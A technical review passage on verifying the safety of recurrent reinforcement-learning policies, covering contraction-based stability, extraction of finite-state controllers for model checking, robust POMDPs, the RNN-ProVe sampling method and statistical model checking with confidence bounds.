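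In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) found that a GRU built to contract was more accurate than an ordinary one at correcting a mobile robot's estimate of its own position. The ordinary GRU had also learned to forget its starting memory in all 20 trials they plotted, but this does not prove that it always will.

There is a compromise, which is to forget noise but not the cue. Consider a single unit with the update

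$$h' = \tanh(2h + x)$$

The memory $h$ starts at 0 and receives 1.5 for a left cue or −1.5 for a right cue. Every reading, including the first, can be off by up to 0.3. After a left cue, $h$ is at least tanh(1.2) = 0.83. Whenever $h$ is at least 0.8, its next value is at least tanh(1.3) = 0.86. The interval from 0.8 to 1 is therefore invariant after a left cue, as is its mirror image after a right cue. Within each interval, the difference between two values of $h$ shrinks by nearly half or more at every step, but noise of this size cannot move the memory from one interval to the other. The invariant has two parts with a gap between them, so a verifier that uses convex sets has to find each part separately.

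### Stability of the whole loop

The bounds on contracting memories treat the inputs as free. When the environment responds to the policy, contraction of each part is not enough. Suppose the world state and the memory follow

$$s' = 0.5\,s + 2h, \qquad h' = 0.5\,h + s$$

Each of the two systems halves its own old value, so each contracts when the other is held fixed. Together they are unstable, and differences between trajectories can grow by a factor of 1.91 per step. *React to Surprises* (2025) gives a subtler counterexample for partially observed nonlinear systems, in which adding a contracting controller to a contracting loop can produce a system that settles into different trajectories depending on where it starts.

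*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that combining a contracting observer with a controller gives a stable loop when the controlled machine is modelled by a recurrent network. The observer estimates the machine's hidden state from measurements, and the controller must be one that would make the loop contract if it had direct access to that state.

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, compute an invariant for such a loop. They model the machine as a recurrent network with sigmoid-like activations and control it by a linear rule. They then look for a matrix $S$ such that

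$$V(x) = x^\top S^{-1} x$$

decreases at every step, where $x$ is the state of the whole loop. If it does so wherever $V(x) \le 1$, no step can leave that region, which is an ellipsoid, and every run that starts inside it settles at the equilibrium. To find $S$, they replace each activation by simple bounds on its graph, which turns the requirement into matrix inequalities that standard solvers can handle.

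An earlier kind of condition requires stability from every starting state. La Bella and colleagues show that it can never hold if the loop contains an integrator, a unit that adds up past errors so that the controller can remove a persistent one. The condition requires the loop to be stable even if the activations output zero, but an integrator then keeps its stored value forever. Their regional conditions avoid this by using tighter bounds that are valid only near the equilibrium.

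La Bella and colleagues tested two regional conditions on a simulated chemical process in which the controller regulates acidity. They report that the first certified a larger region but led to numerical problems when the network had more than three states. The second could be solved at every size they tried, up to 50 states. With both, requiring better control performance made the certified region smaller. The region proves safety only if it contains all the permitted starting states and no unsafe states, and the conditions do not check either requirement. They leave loops with LSTM or GRU controllers to future work.

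## Replacing the memory by a finite controller

The corridor agent only has to remember whether it has seen no cue, a left cue or a right cue. If its memory could take just those three values, a verifier could list every situation the agent can be in and would not need enclosures. Several methods therefore replace a recurrent network's memory with a finite one before attempting a proof.

### The controller and its Markov chain

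A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory is always at one of finitely many nodes. Two probability tables, $\delta$ and $\eta$, define it. When the memory is at node $n$ and the agent observes $o$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\delta(a \mid n, o)$, and the memory then moves to node $n'$ with probability $\eta(n' \mid n, o)$.

In the corridor, the nodes are "empty", "left" and "right". The controller starts at "empty", a cue moves it to the matching node, and a blank leaves it at its current node. At the junction it turns according to its node, and if it is still at "empty" it drives into the wall.

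As noted earlier, fixing such a controller turns a finite POMDP into a finite Markov chain over the joint states $(s, n)$. If $o$ is the observation in world state $s$, the chance of moving from $(s, n)$ to $(s', n')$ is

$$P(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, o) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n, o)\, T(s, a, s')$$

This assumes that each world state produces a single observation. One can rewrite any finite POMDP this way by adding states, for example by splitting "at the sign" into one state where the sign is readable and one where it isn't.

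A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes the probability $p(s, n)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from each joint state:

- $p = 1$ if the joint state is unsafe
- $p = 0$ if no path leads from it to an unsafe one
- otherwise, $p(s, n) = \sum_{s', n'} P(s', n' \mid s, n)\; p(s', n')$

Solving these equations together gives the probabilities for runs of any length. In the original corridor, the agent can reach the junction only with its controller in the node that matches its cue, so the probability of a crash is 0.

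Suppose instead that dirt hides the sign in one reading out of ten. After each reading the agent drives on with probability 0.8, and otherwise its wheels slip and it reads the sign again. Let $p$ be the probability of a crash when the agent is at the sign with an empty memory. To crash, it has to miss the cue and then either drive on or slip back into the same situation:

$$p = 0.1\,(0.8 + 0.2\,p)$$

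The solution is $p = 0.08/0.98$, or about 8.2%. This includes runs in which the wheels slip any number of times.

If a policy sees the full state, a verifier can build the chain from the network itself. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does this by querying the trained policy directly. For a recurrent network, the chain would need a state for every pair of world state and hidden state that can occur together, and there may be infinitely many such pairs. The verifier therefore first needs a finite controller that behaves like the network.

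### Squeezing the hidden state into a few codes

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract one with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They round each unit of the middle layer to −1, 0 or 1, so a layer with $B$ units can produce at most $3^B$ different codes. They call this a quantised bottleneck. The procedure has five steps:

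1. Run the trained policy many times and record its hidden states and the features it computes from its observations.
2. Train one bottleneck to reproduce the hidden states and another to reproduce the features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that the memory passes through its bottleneck at every step. If performance drops, train the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.
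4. Run the modified network, list the codes that appear, and record which code follows which under each observation.
5. Merge codes that always lead to the same behaviour.

Rounding complicates training because a small change in a unit's value usually doesn't change the rounded result, so the gradient is usually zero. Koul and colleagues ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. They also use the activation $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which is flat around zero, so that units can settle at 0 as well as at −1 and 1.

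The first tests used small tasks whose smallest possible controller was already known, and the method found that controller in 11 of 12 settings. In another test, a network had to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four nodes. A bottleneck of 16 units produced exactly four nodes after merging, while one of 8 units produced 115 nodes and only 96% accuracy. So a coarser code can make the controller both larger and less accurate.

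They then applied it to six Atari games. The table gives the results with 64 bottleneck units for the memory and 400 for the observations.

| Game | Original score | Score with bottlenecks | Codes seen | Nodes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 |
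| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 |

With 64 units there are about $3 \times 10^{30}$ possible codes, but the networks used at most a few thousand. The Pong controller does not use its memory, since each observation leads to the same node whatever the current node is. The Bowling controller plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

The worrying case is Breakout, where the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the modified one doesn't and runs out of time. Koul and colleagues traced the lost score to rare situations like this one, which the bottlenecks reproduced badly. They had added random actions to the recorded runs to make them more varied, but this was not enough. Safety failures also tend to go undetected in rare situations.

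Koul and colleagues wanted to understand the policies and did not verify them. Verification also requires the transition probabilities of the environment.

### Extracting, checking and repairing

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, connect the extraction to a model checker. They start from a known finite POMDP and a requirement, such as "reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.9". To get training data, they solve the easier problem in which the agent can see the state, and record the resulting observations and actions. An LSTM learns to imitate these recordings, and a quantised bottleneck turns it into a finite controller. The observations are already finite, so they need the bottleneck only for the memory.

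The model checker gives the probability of success from every joint state, so if the controller fails the check, Carr and colleagues can collect the critical joint states, in which the controller does badly. They choose between two possible repairs by measuring how random the controller's actions are in these states. The measure is the entropy of the action probabilities, scaled so that 0 means the controller always picks the same action and 1 means it picks all actions equally often.

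- If the average entropy is above a threshold such as 0.5, the network is probably guessing, so it gets more training data.
- If the average is below the threshold, the network seems to know what it wants to do but the controller may be too coarse to copy it, so they enlarge the bottleneck and extract again.

(The overview in the 2020 paper states this rule the other way round, but its detailed description and the journal version both give it as above.)

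In their small example, the agent starts in one of three states that look alike and has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the method adds memory. A two-node controller can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

In the journal version, Carr and colleagues also change how they collect new data. For each observation, they use a linear program to find the action probabilities that maximise the worst-case chance of success across the states that produce that observation. The new runs start from critical states and follow these probabilities, so the agent trains where it failed, with actions that work reasonably well whichever state it is in.

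They compared the method with two POMDP solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP. In the maze and grid tasks, the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. In the navigation tasks, it has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving one, and the value is the probability of success. The table gives the 2020 results, with the better solver's results in the last column.

| Task | States | Nodes | Value | Seconds | Better solver |
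|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 2 | 4.33 | 80 | 4.30 in 0.09 s |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 160 | 12.04 in 134 s |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 5 | 23.02 | 210 | out of memory |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 250 | 5.42 in 2 s |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | 6,514 | out of memory |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 160 | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| Navigation(5) | 625 | 8 | 0.95 | 312 | out of memory |
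| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 8,173 | out of memory |

Both solvers ran out of memory on a maze with only 38 states, which shows how much harder finding a good POMDP policy is than checking one. In the journal version, the method also handled navigation on a 30 × 30 grid, with a success probability of 0.97 after 17 hours, but it ran out of time on a 40 × 40 grid. For grids of 20 × 20 and larger, the training data came from a 10 × 10 grid.

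Carr and colleagues write that their values are within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly right for the smallest tasks, but in Maze(5) and Grid(5) the cost is 9 to 10% higher than the solver's. The results were worse still in the RockSample tasks, where a rover can use a noisy sensor to check whether a rock is worth drilling. The extracted controllers earned 9 to 22% less there than SolvePOMDP's. The training data came from an agent that could see everything and therefore never needed to check a rock, so Carr and colleagues had to force some checks into the data.

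Model checking took little time in the small tasks. In Navigation(5), it took 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took 206 and extraction 80. In the largest tasks, building and checking the chain took most of the time.

More nodes improved the results, usually up to a bound of 6 to 8. For tasks with several stages, such as travelling back and forth between two places, the journal version also tests adding a small automaton to the POMDP to track which stage the agent has reached. On a slippery 4 × 4 grid, this raised the success probability from 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.90 for PRISM-POMDP. On the 10 × 10 version, it did not change the success probability and took over twice as long.

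Most of these controllers are not strictly safe, because some runs end in a violation. The model checker computes the exact probability of a violation. Even the best policy can't always avoid a randomly moving obstacle, so a requirement of zero collisions may be impossible to meet.

### Reinforcement learning first, extraction afterwards

Imitating an agent that sees everything limits what the network can learn. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead train the network by reinforcement learning. Their system, Lexpop, uses the POMDP only as a simulator while training a 32-unit LSTM. It then extracts a controller and checks it against the full model.

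Neither of its two extraction methods looks at the LSTM's hidden states. Both learn from about a million recorded steps of observations and actions:

- **Alergia** puts all the recorded histories into a tree, then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no difference between what the policy does after each. The data determine the size of the controller.
- **SIG** trains a second network whose memory is one of $k$ nodes, and the user chooses $k$. At each step the network computes a score for every node and draws the next node at random, with higher scores more likely.

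A random draw has no useful gradient, so during training SIG replaces it with a weighted mix of nodes:

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((q + g)/\tau\big)$$

Here $q$ holds the scores, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. As training lowers $\tau$, the mix gets closer to a single node. After training, Hudák and colleagues run the network once on every combination of node and observation, which completely fills in both the controller's tables. A table built only from recorded runs can lack entries for combinations that never came up.

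They compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers directly. SAYNT had 30 minutes, while Lexpop trained for about 23 minutes and took 2 to 8 more to extract a controller. Results are success probabilities for the last three tasks and total rewards for the others, so higher is always better. Lexpop's numbers are averages over the middle half of ten runs, and the network's values are estimates from simulation. SIG used three nodes throughout.

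| Task | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
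| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Lexpop beat SAYNT on the five largest tasks and lost on the two smallest, though only narrowly in the maze. Controllers with three nodes kept most of the network's performance. With unlimited data, Alergia is guaranteed to recover the network's underlying controller if one exists, a guarantee SIG lacks. In practice, SIG did about as well or better, and its controllers were smaller and faster to verify. Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' method to run, so there is no direct comparison between the two methods.

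### When the model itself is uncertain

The proofs so far assume that the POMDP is exactly right. One way to relax this is to verify the controller against a family of POMDPs. In Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, the true environment is one member of a known finite family, and the agent isn't told which. In their small example, an agent must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. A two-node controller optimised for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other grids. Their robust controller, also with two nodes, hits it with a probability of at most about 2% in every grid.

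A family can have thousands of members, so checking each one separately would be slow. Galesloot and colleagues use a verification technique that exploits what the members have in common to find the one where the controller does worst. They improve the controller on that member and repeat the process.

Lexpop has a similar loop. It extracts a controller, finds the POMDP on which that controller does worst, adds that POMDP to the training set and continues training the network. Galesloot and colleagues' method did somewhat better than Lexpop on two of the smaller families. On a drone task with 3,200 POMDPs of up to 44,000 states each, its worst-case success probability was 0.01, while Lexpop's was 0.59. The gradient calculations in Galesloot and colleagues' method go through the whole state space and were so slow on this task that Hudák and colleagues had to limit its controllers to one node.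 Lexpop did much worse on the drone task when it trained on randomly chosen POMDPs instead of the worst ones.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, allow each transition probability to lie anywhere in an interval. The controller then produces a chain with intervals, and the verifier assumes the worst value at every step. For example, if the chance that dirt hides the corridor sign is somewhere between 5% and 15%, the worst case is

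$$p = \frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.15 \times 0.2} \approx 12.4\%$$

The calculation allows the environment's probabilities to depend on the controller's node, although in a real environment they don't depend on the agent's memory. This can only make the result more pessimistic, so the bound stays valid.

The controller is built by grouping a recurrent network's hidden states into clusters and computing the transitions between clusters from the network. On three of four benchmarks, the typical controller built this way had a lower worst-case cost than one produced by directly optimising a controller of fixed size. On the fourth, direct optimisation did much better with three nodes (31.57 against 56.20), but its cost rose to 101.12 with nine. More nodes mean more variables to optimise, which seems to outweigh the benefit of the extra memory.

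### Does the proof cover the network?

All these proofs are about the controller. Carr and colleagues note that their guarantees don't directly carry over to the recurrent network.

Sometimes they carry over. In the corridor with the slipping wheels, the original network adds 1 to its memory each time it reads the left cue, so its memory can be (1, 0), (2, 0) or (5, 0). The controller represents all of these with one state, "left". The network turns left with any of these memories, and every observation that can follow leads to another memory that the controller represents as "left". The controller and the network therefore always take the same actions, and the 8.2% applies to both.

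By contrast, the network that halves its memory at each step can crash even when its extracted controller is proved safe. Suppose someone extracts a controller from runs in a corridor of two steps. After a left cue, the network's memory is (1, 0), then (0.5, 0) at the junction, which is just enough for it to turn left. Extraction could reasonably assign both memories to the node "left" and have a blank leave the node unchanged. This controller matches the network in every run in that corridor. In a corridor of three steps, a model checker would correctly prove that the controller never crashes, but the network reaches the junction with memory (0.25, 0) and drives into the wall every time.

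Ruling this out requires proving that the network and the controller agree for every feasible hidden state. The proof requires knowing or enclosing the feasible hidden states, which the controller was supposed to make unnecessary.

A weaker link is easier to get. Suppose both policies are deterministic, and in a fraction ε of the network's runs the controller would have chosen a different action at some point. The two runs are the same until that point, so the network's probability of a violation is at most the controller's plus ε. If the controller has a violation in 1% of its runs and the two disagree in 2% of the network's runs, the network has a violation in at most 3%. But ε usually has to be estimated by sampling, so the result is a statistical estimate, not a proof.

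### Deploying the controller instead

The obvious reply is to discard the network and deploy the controller. Then the proof covers exactly the policy that runs, and the network is only used to find that policy. Hudák and colleagues use their networks this way. Koul and colleagues' modified network has finite memory, so keeping it would also work, provided that the table covers every combination that can occur. For someone who is free to choose what to deploy, this reply seems right to me as far as the proof is concerned, but it has drawbacks.

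First, the controller can perform worse than the network it replaces. The loss was small in Lexpop's single-model tasks but larger for some families of POMDPs. On one family, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the memory limit from SIG's network, its performance matched the original network's again, so the limit was responsible for the gap.

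The second drawback is that the chain requires a finite list of world states with known probabilities, or at least a known family or known intervals of probabilities. A robot with a camera has no such list. One can compress its images into finitely many codes, as Koul and colleagues did for Atari, but someone still has to work out how likely each code is in each situation.

The third is size. Marzari and Marchesini object that discretising the hidden state scales exponentially with its dimension, which restricts the approach to small networks. The number of possible codes does grow this way, but the Atari networks used only a tiny fraction of theirs, and with SIG the user sets the number of nodes. The objection is stronger for tasks that need a lot of memory. A network could store 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts in 20 units, while a controller needs a node for every combination, which is over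 a million. With a world of 100,000 states, the chain could then have about 100 billion joint states. The largest controllers that Carr and colleagues and Hudák and colleagues extracted in the experiments above had 16 and 20 nodes.

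## Estimating how often feasible memories lead to violations

When a policy's memory is too large for a finite controller and the enclosures are too loose for a proof, a tester can still sample many memories, check what the policy does with each, and report the share that leads to a violation. This method is not sound, because a sample can miss a rare violation, but it works on networks that exact methods can't handle, and it gives a rate instead of a yes or no. The difficult part is sampling memories that the policy can actually have.

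### Learning which memories are feasible

Marzari and Marchesini learn this from data. Their method, RNN-ProVe, takes a world state $s$, such as a grid cell next to an obstacle, and estimates what share of the memories the agent can have there lead to a bad action:

1. While the policy trains, record pairs of world state and hidden state.
2. Train a classifier, a small network that takes a pair $(s, h)$ and predicts whether memory $h$ is feasible in state $s$.
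3. Draw memories uniformly at random from the box of all values the memory could take.
4. Discard the ones that the classifier rejects for $s$.
5. Give each remaining memory to the policy, together with the observation that belongs to $s$, and count the bad actions. The estimate is this count divided by the number of accepted memories.

Recording memories during training helps coverage because the agent is still exploring and gets into unusual situations. But the finished policy may never take some of those exploratory actions, and its weights are different, so the same history can produce a different memory. Some recorded memories may therefore be infeasible for the finished policy. Recording runs of the finished policy would avoid this but give less variety.

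A classifier also needs examples of infeasible memories, and Marzari and Marchesini don't explain how they obtained these. This matters for the guarantee because the classifier's measured error rate depends on the examples used to test it.

### How many samples it takes

RNN-ProVe has to estimate two rates from samples: how often the classifier is wrong, and how often an accepted memory leads to a bad action. For both, Marzari and Marchesini use Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent results lie between 0 and 1, and their average is $\hat\mu$ while the true mean is $\mu$, then

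$$\Pr(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here each result is 1 for an error or a violation and 0 otherwise. To keep the right-hand side at or below a chosen failure probability $\delta$, one solves for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

In their example, the total error should be at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. The classifier was wrong on 1% of its validation examples, which leaves 4 points. They allot 2 points to the uncertainty about the classifier's error rate and 2 points to the uncertainty about the violation rate. They also split the permitted failure probability of 0.001 in half. Each estimate then needs

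$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.0005)}{2 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{8.294}{0.0008} \approx 10{,}368$$

The paper gives $\ln(2000)$ and 10,362 here, which appears to be a slip. The samples used to estimate the violation rate must be memories that the classifier accepts, so if it accepts one draw in eight, the method needs about 83,000 draws.

The main advantage of this approach is that the number of samples $n$ doesn't depend on the size of the memory. It does depend on the precision $\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $n$.

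### Results on grids and a two-agent task

The main tests used GRU policies that navigate a grid where obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells. The agent sees only the cells next to it, and a violation is an action that leads to a collision. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per grid size and compared three methods. Uniform sampling skips the classifier and uses every memory drawn from the box. The baseline is the exact volume computation from earlier sections, which also needs a feasibility test. The table gives the average violation rates, with a million draws for each sampling method.

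| Grid | Memory units | Uniform sampling | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Stated error of RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.027 s | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.021 s | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | timeout at 45 min | 0.79% in 0.022 s | 2.61 points |

The times for RNN-ProVe are too short to include training the classifier. On the 4 × 4 grid, the baseline used an exact feasibility test, so the close agreement there is evidence that the classifier worked. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement there supports the sampling but not the classifier.

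These figures also show how much infeasible memories distort an estimate based on uniform sampling. On the 4 × 4 grid, 23.87% of all draws led to a violation. The classifier accepted 12.7% of the draws, and 1.42% of those led to a violation, which is 0.18% of all draws. So over 99% of the violations came from memories that the classifier rejected. The share is 93% for the 8 × 8 grid and 98% for the 16 × 16 grid. Uniform sampling even ranks the policies wrongly, making the 4 × 4 policies look worst although the 8 × 8 policies have by far the highest violation rate over feasible memories.

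RNN-ProVe works state by state, so it can also map where the policy is fragile. On the 8 × 8 grid, violations were concentrated in particular cells near obstacles.

In the two-agent task, the agents have to push a box that neither can move alone, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The property requires both to choose to push when they are in position. RNN-ProVe estimated violation rates of 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid with 16 memory units per agent and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid with 32. The method reports the rate for the worse agent, so the chance that at least one fails can be higher, up to the sum of the two agents' rates.

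The stated errors here were 1.76 and 2.12 points, larger than the estimates. The error also exceeds the estimate for the 16 × 16 navigation grid, where the result is compatible with violation rates of both zero and 3.4%.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Marzari and Marchesini prove a theorem about the fraction of the box's volume taken up by feasible memories that lead to a violation. According to the theorem, RNN-ProVe's estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of this fraction with probability at least $1 - \delta$. There are several problems with this.

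As noted earlier, the feasible memories in these tasks have volume zero, so the true fraction is always 0. A program that always answered "0" would therefore meet the guarantee with no error. RNN-ProVe's estimate of 13.37% for the 8 × 8 grid is off by more than ten times its stated error. The natural fix is to count small regions around the real memories as feasible too, which is presumably what the classifier learns to do.

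Even then, the theorem divides by the whole box, while the method divides by the number of accepted samples. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the draws, so the accepted memories that led to a violation made up 13.37% of the accepted sample but about 1.5% of the box. These figures differ by about 12 points, much more than the stated error of 1.05 points.

Dividing by the number of draws would fix this. If the classifier's validation examples were also uniform draws from the box, the proof would then work, because the classifier can change the count only through memories it misclassifies. But the result would be less useful, since a policy could get a low rate just because few memories in the box are feasible.

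The share of accepted memories is the more informative number, but it is also more sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier had an error rate of 1.64% and accepted 12.7% of the draws. Suppose the error rate applies to uniform draws. If all the mistakes were infeasible memories that the classifier accepted, they would make up 1.64/12.7, or about 13%, of the accepted sample. Mistakes in the other direction could matter more. If the classifier wrongly rejected feasible memories that all lead to a violation, the true share would be

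$$\frac{0.10 + 1.64}{12.7 + 1.64} \approx 12\%$$

instead of 0.79%. (The 0.10 is the percentage of draws that the classifier accepted and that led to a violation.) Such an extreme case is unlikely, but a guarantee with a stated error of 2.61 points has to cover it. On the two smaller grids, the classifier's error rate was at most 0.03%, so the problem hardly arises there.

Drawing more memories can't reduce the classifier's error rate, which accounts for 1.64 of those 2.61 points, or make the estimate of that rate more precise. Yet on the 4 × 4 grid, the stated error fell from 3.11 points with 100,000 draws to 1.0 with a million. These figures match the formula only if the validation set grew along with the accepted sample, and Marzari and Marchesini don't report the validation set's size.

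### Volume is not frequency

A rate based on volume also doesn't measure how often the policy fails in use. In the earlier corridor example, the sign is missing in one run out of a thousand, and only the memory (0, 0) leads to a crash. If the classifier accepts an equally large region around each of the three possible memories, a third of the accepted memories lead to a crash, although the agent crashes in 0.1% of runs. The estimate can also be too low. If one bad memory occurs in most runs and a hundred good ones occur rarely, the estimate would be about 1%.

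Marzari and Marchesini interpret their percentages as the likelihood of undesired behaviour when the agent reaches a state "from arbitrary feasible histories". This interpretation is correct only if regions of equal volume are equally likely, which training does not ensure.

They acknowledge that RNN-ProVe handles only discrete states, actions and observations, and that it needs too many samples when violations are extremely rare. They also note that listing the feasible histories may be easier for very small problems. The results depend on how well training covered the feasible histories and on the classifier's accuracy. They consider this dependence unavoidable for any method that learns from data.

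The best argument for RNN-ProVe is probably that designers often want a rare memory to count as much as a common one. A failure that is rare in the training environment may be common elsewhere, and an estimate based on volume does not discount it for being rare. The 4 × 4 result also suggests that the estimates can be accurate when the classifier is good. RNN-ProVe is therefore useful for quickly finding states where a policy is fragile, but its percentages are not yet guarantees.

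### Simulating whole episodes

A simpler way to get feasible memories is to run the finished policy in its environment from start to finish and count the runs that contain a violation. Every memory in these runs is feasible because the policy produced it, so the tester doesn't need a classifier. This method, called statistical model checking, requires a simulator but not the transition probabilities needed for exact model checking of a finite controller.

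Suppose $n$ independent runs contain no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean runs to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. After $n$ clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that this bound is the largest rate the runs can't rule out, not the chance that the next run will fail. After ten clean runs, the bound is still 26%.

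Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million runs for the 0.1% bound, because it doesn't take into account that results vary little when violations are rare. If there are some violations, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit is the highest rate at which seeing so few violations would still be plausible. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for this purpose. To estimate a rate to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the interval needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding. With this interval, the part of RNN-ProVe's error on the 16 × 16 grid that comes from sampling the violation rate would fall from about 0.49 percentage points to about 0.07.

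Budde and colleagues also warn against computing an interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough, because this tends to stop sampling when the interval happens to be misleadingly narrow. Of the ten tools they surveyed that choose the number of runs to meet a precision set by the user, only two used a sound method.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to simulated robots, with 10,000 episodes per test. An episode counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. A policy passes if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. In a driving task, the best policy failed in 4.60% of episodes, but its upper limit was 5.10%, so it didn't pass. In another task, a policy passed with a failure rate of 2.87%. Its failure rate rose to 68% when they added the highest level of random noise to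 its sensors and actions.

Their policies have no memory, but the method treats a policy as a black box, so it would work for a recurrent policy too. The tester would have to reset the memory before every episode to keep the runs independent, as the formulas assume.

A statistical guarantee can cover far more situations than a mathematical certificate. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) alternate between training a controller and checking it by simulation. They report a statistically verified safe region 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for balancing a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

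### What clean runs leave out

A low failure rate per run can still mean frequent failures over long use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate per action, which leads to a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the simulator differs from the real world, even millions of simulated runs are weak evidence of the real rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for the policy's real performance.

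Whole runs are also inefficient for testing rare situations. If the agent enters a certain cell in one episode out of 10,000, collecting 299 visits takes about three million episodes. RNN-ProVe can test that cell directly, although its classifier will have few recorded memories from that cell to train on.

Finally, a shape drawn around the memories that occur in many sampled runs can't be relied on to enclose the whole reachable set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) show why in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. A shape that misses only 0.1% of the probability can still miss an entire region far away from it, and that region may be the unsafe one.

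Liu and colleagues study continuous systems whose only uncertainty is the starting state. They prove that for some of these systems, the number of samples needed to estimate the reachable set grows exponentially with both the number of dimensions and the length of the run, whatever the method. Even if distances don't grow over time, estimating the set to within a tenth of the starting set's radius with 95% confidence requires at least about 720 samples in four dimensions and 280 million in twelve. If distances can double by the end of the run, the bound for twelve dimensions is 4,096 times larger. These are worst cases, but the largest navigation policy above already has twelve memory units, and the world state adds more dimensions.

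### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to set a limit on the next run's score. The tester scores each of the $k$ recorded runs, for example by giving higher scores to runs in which the agent came closer to an obstacle, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The limit is the score at position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

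For a probability of 99%, this takes only 99 runs, and the limit is the worst score among them. The guarantee is weaker than the one from the 299 clean runs above, because the 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have recorded. If the one set actually recorded has 99 clean runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 3%.

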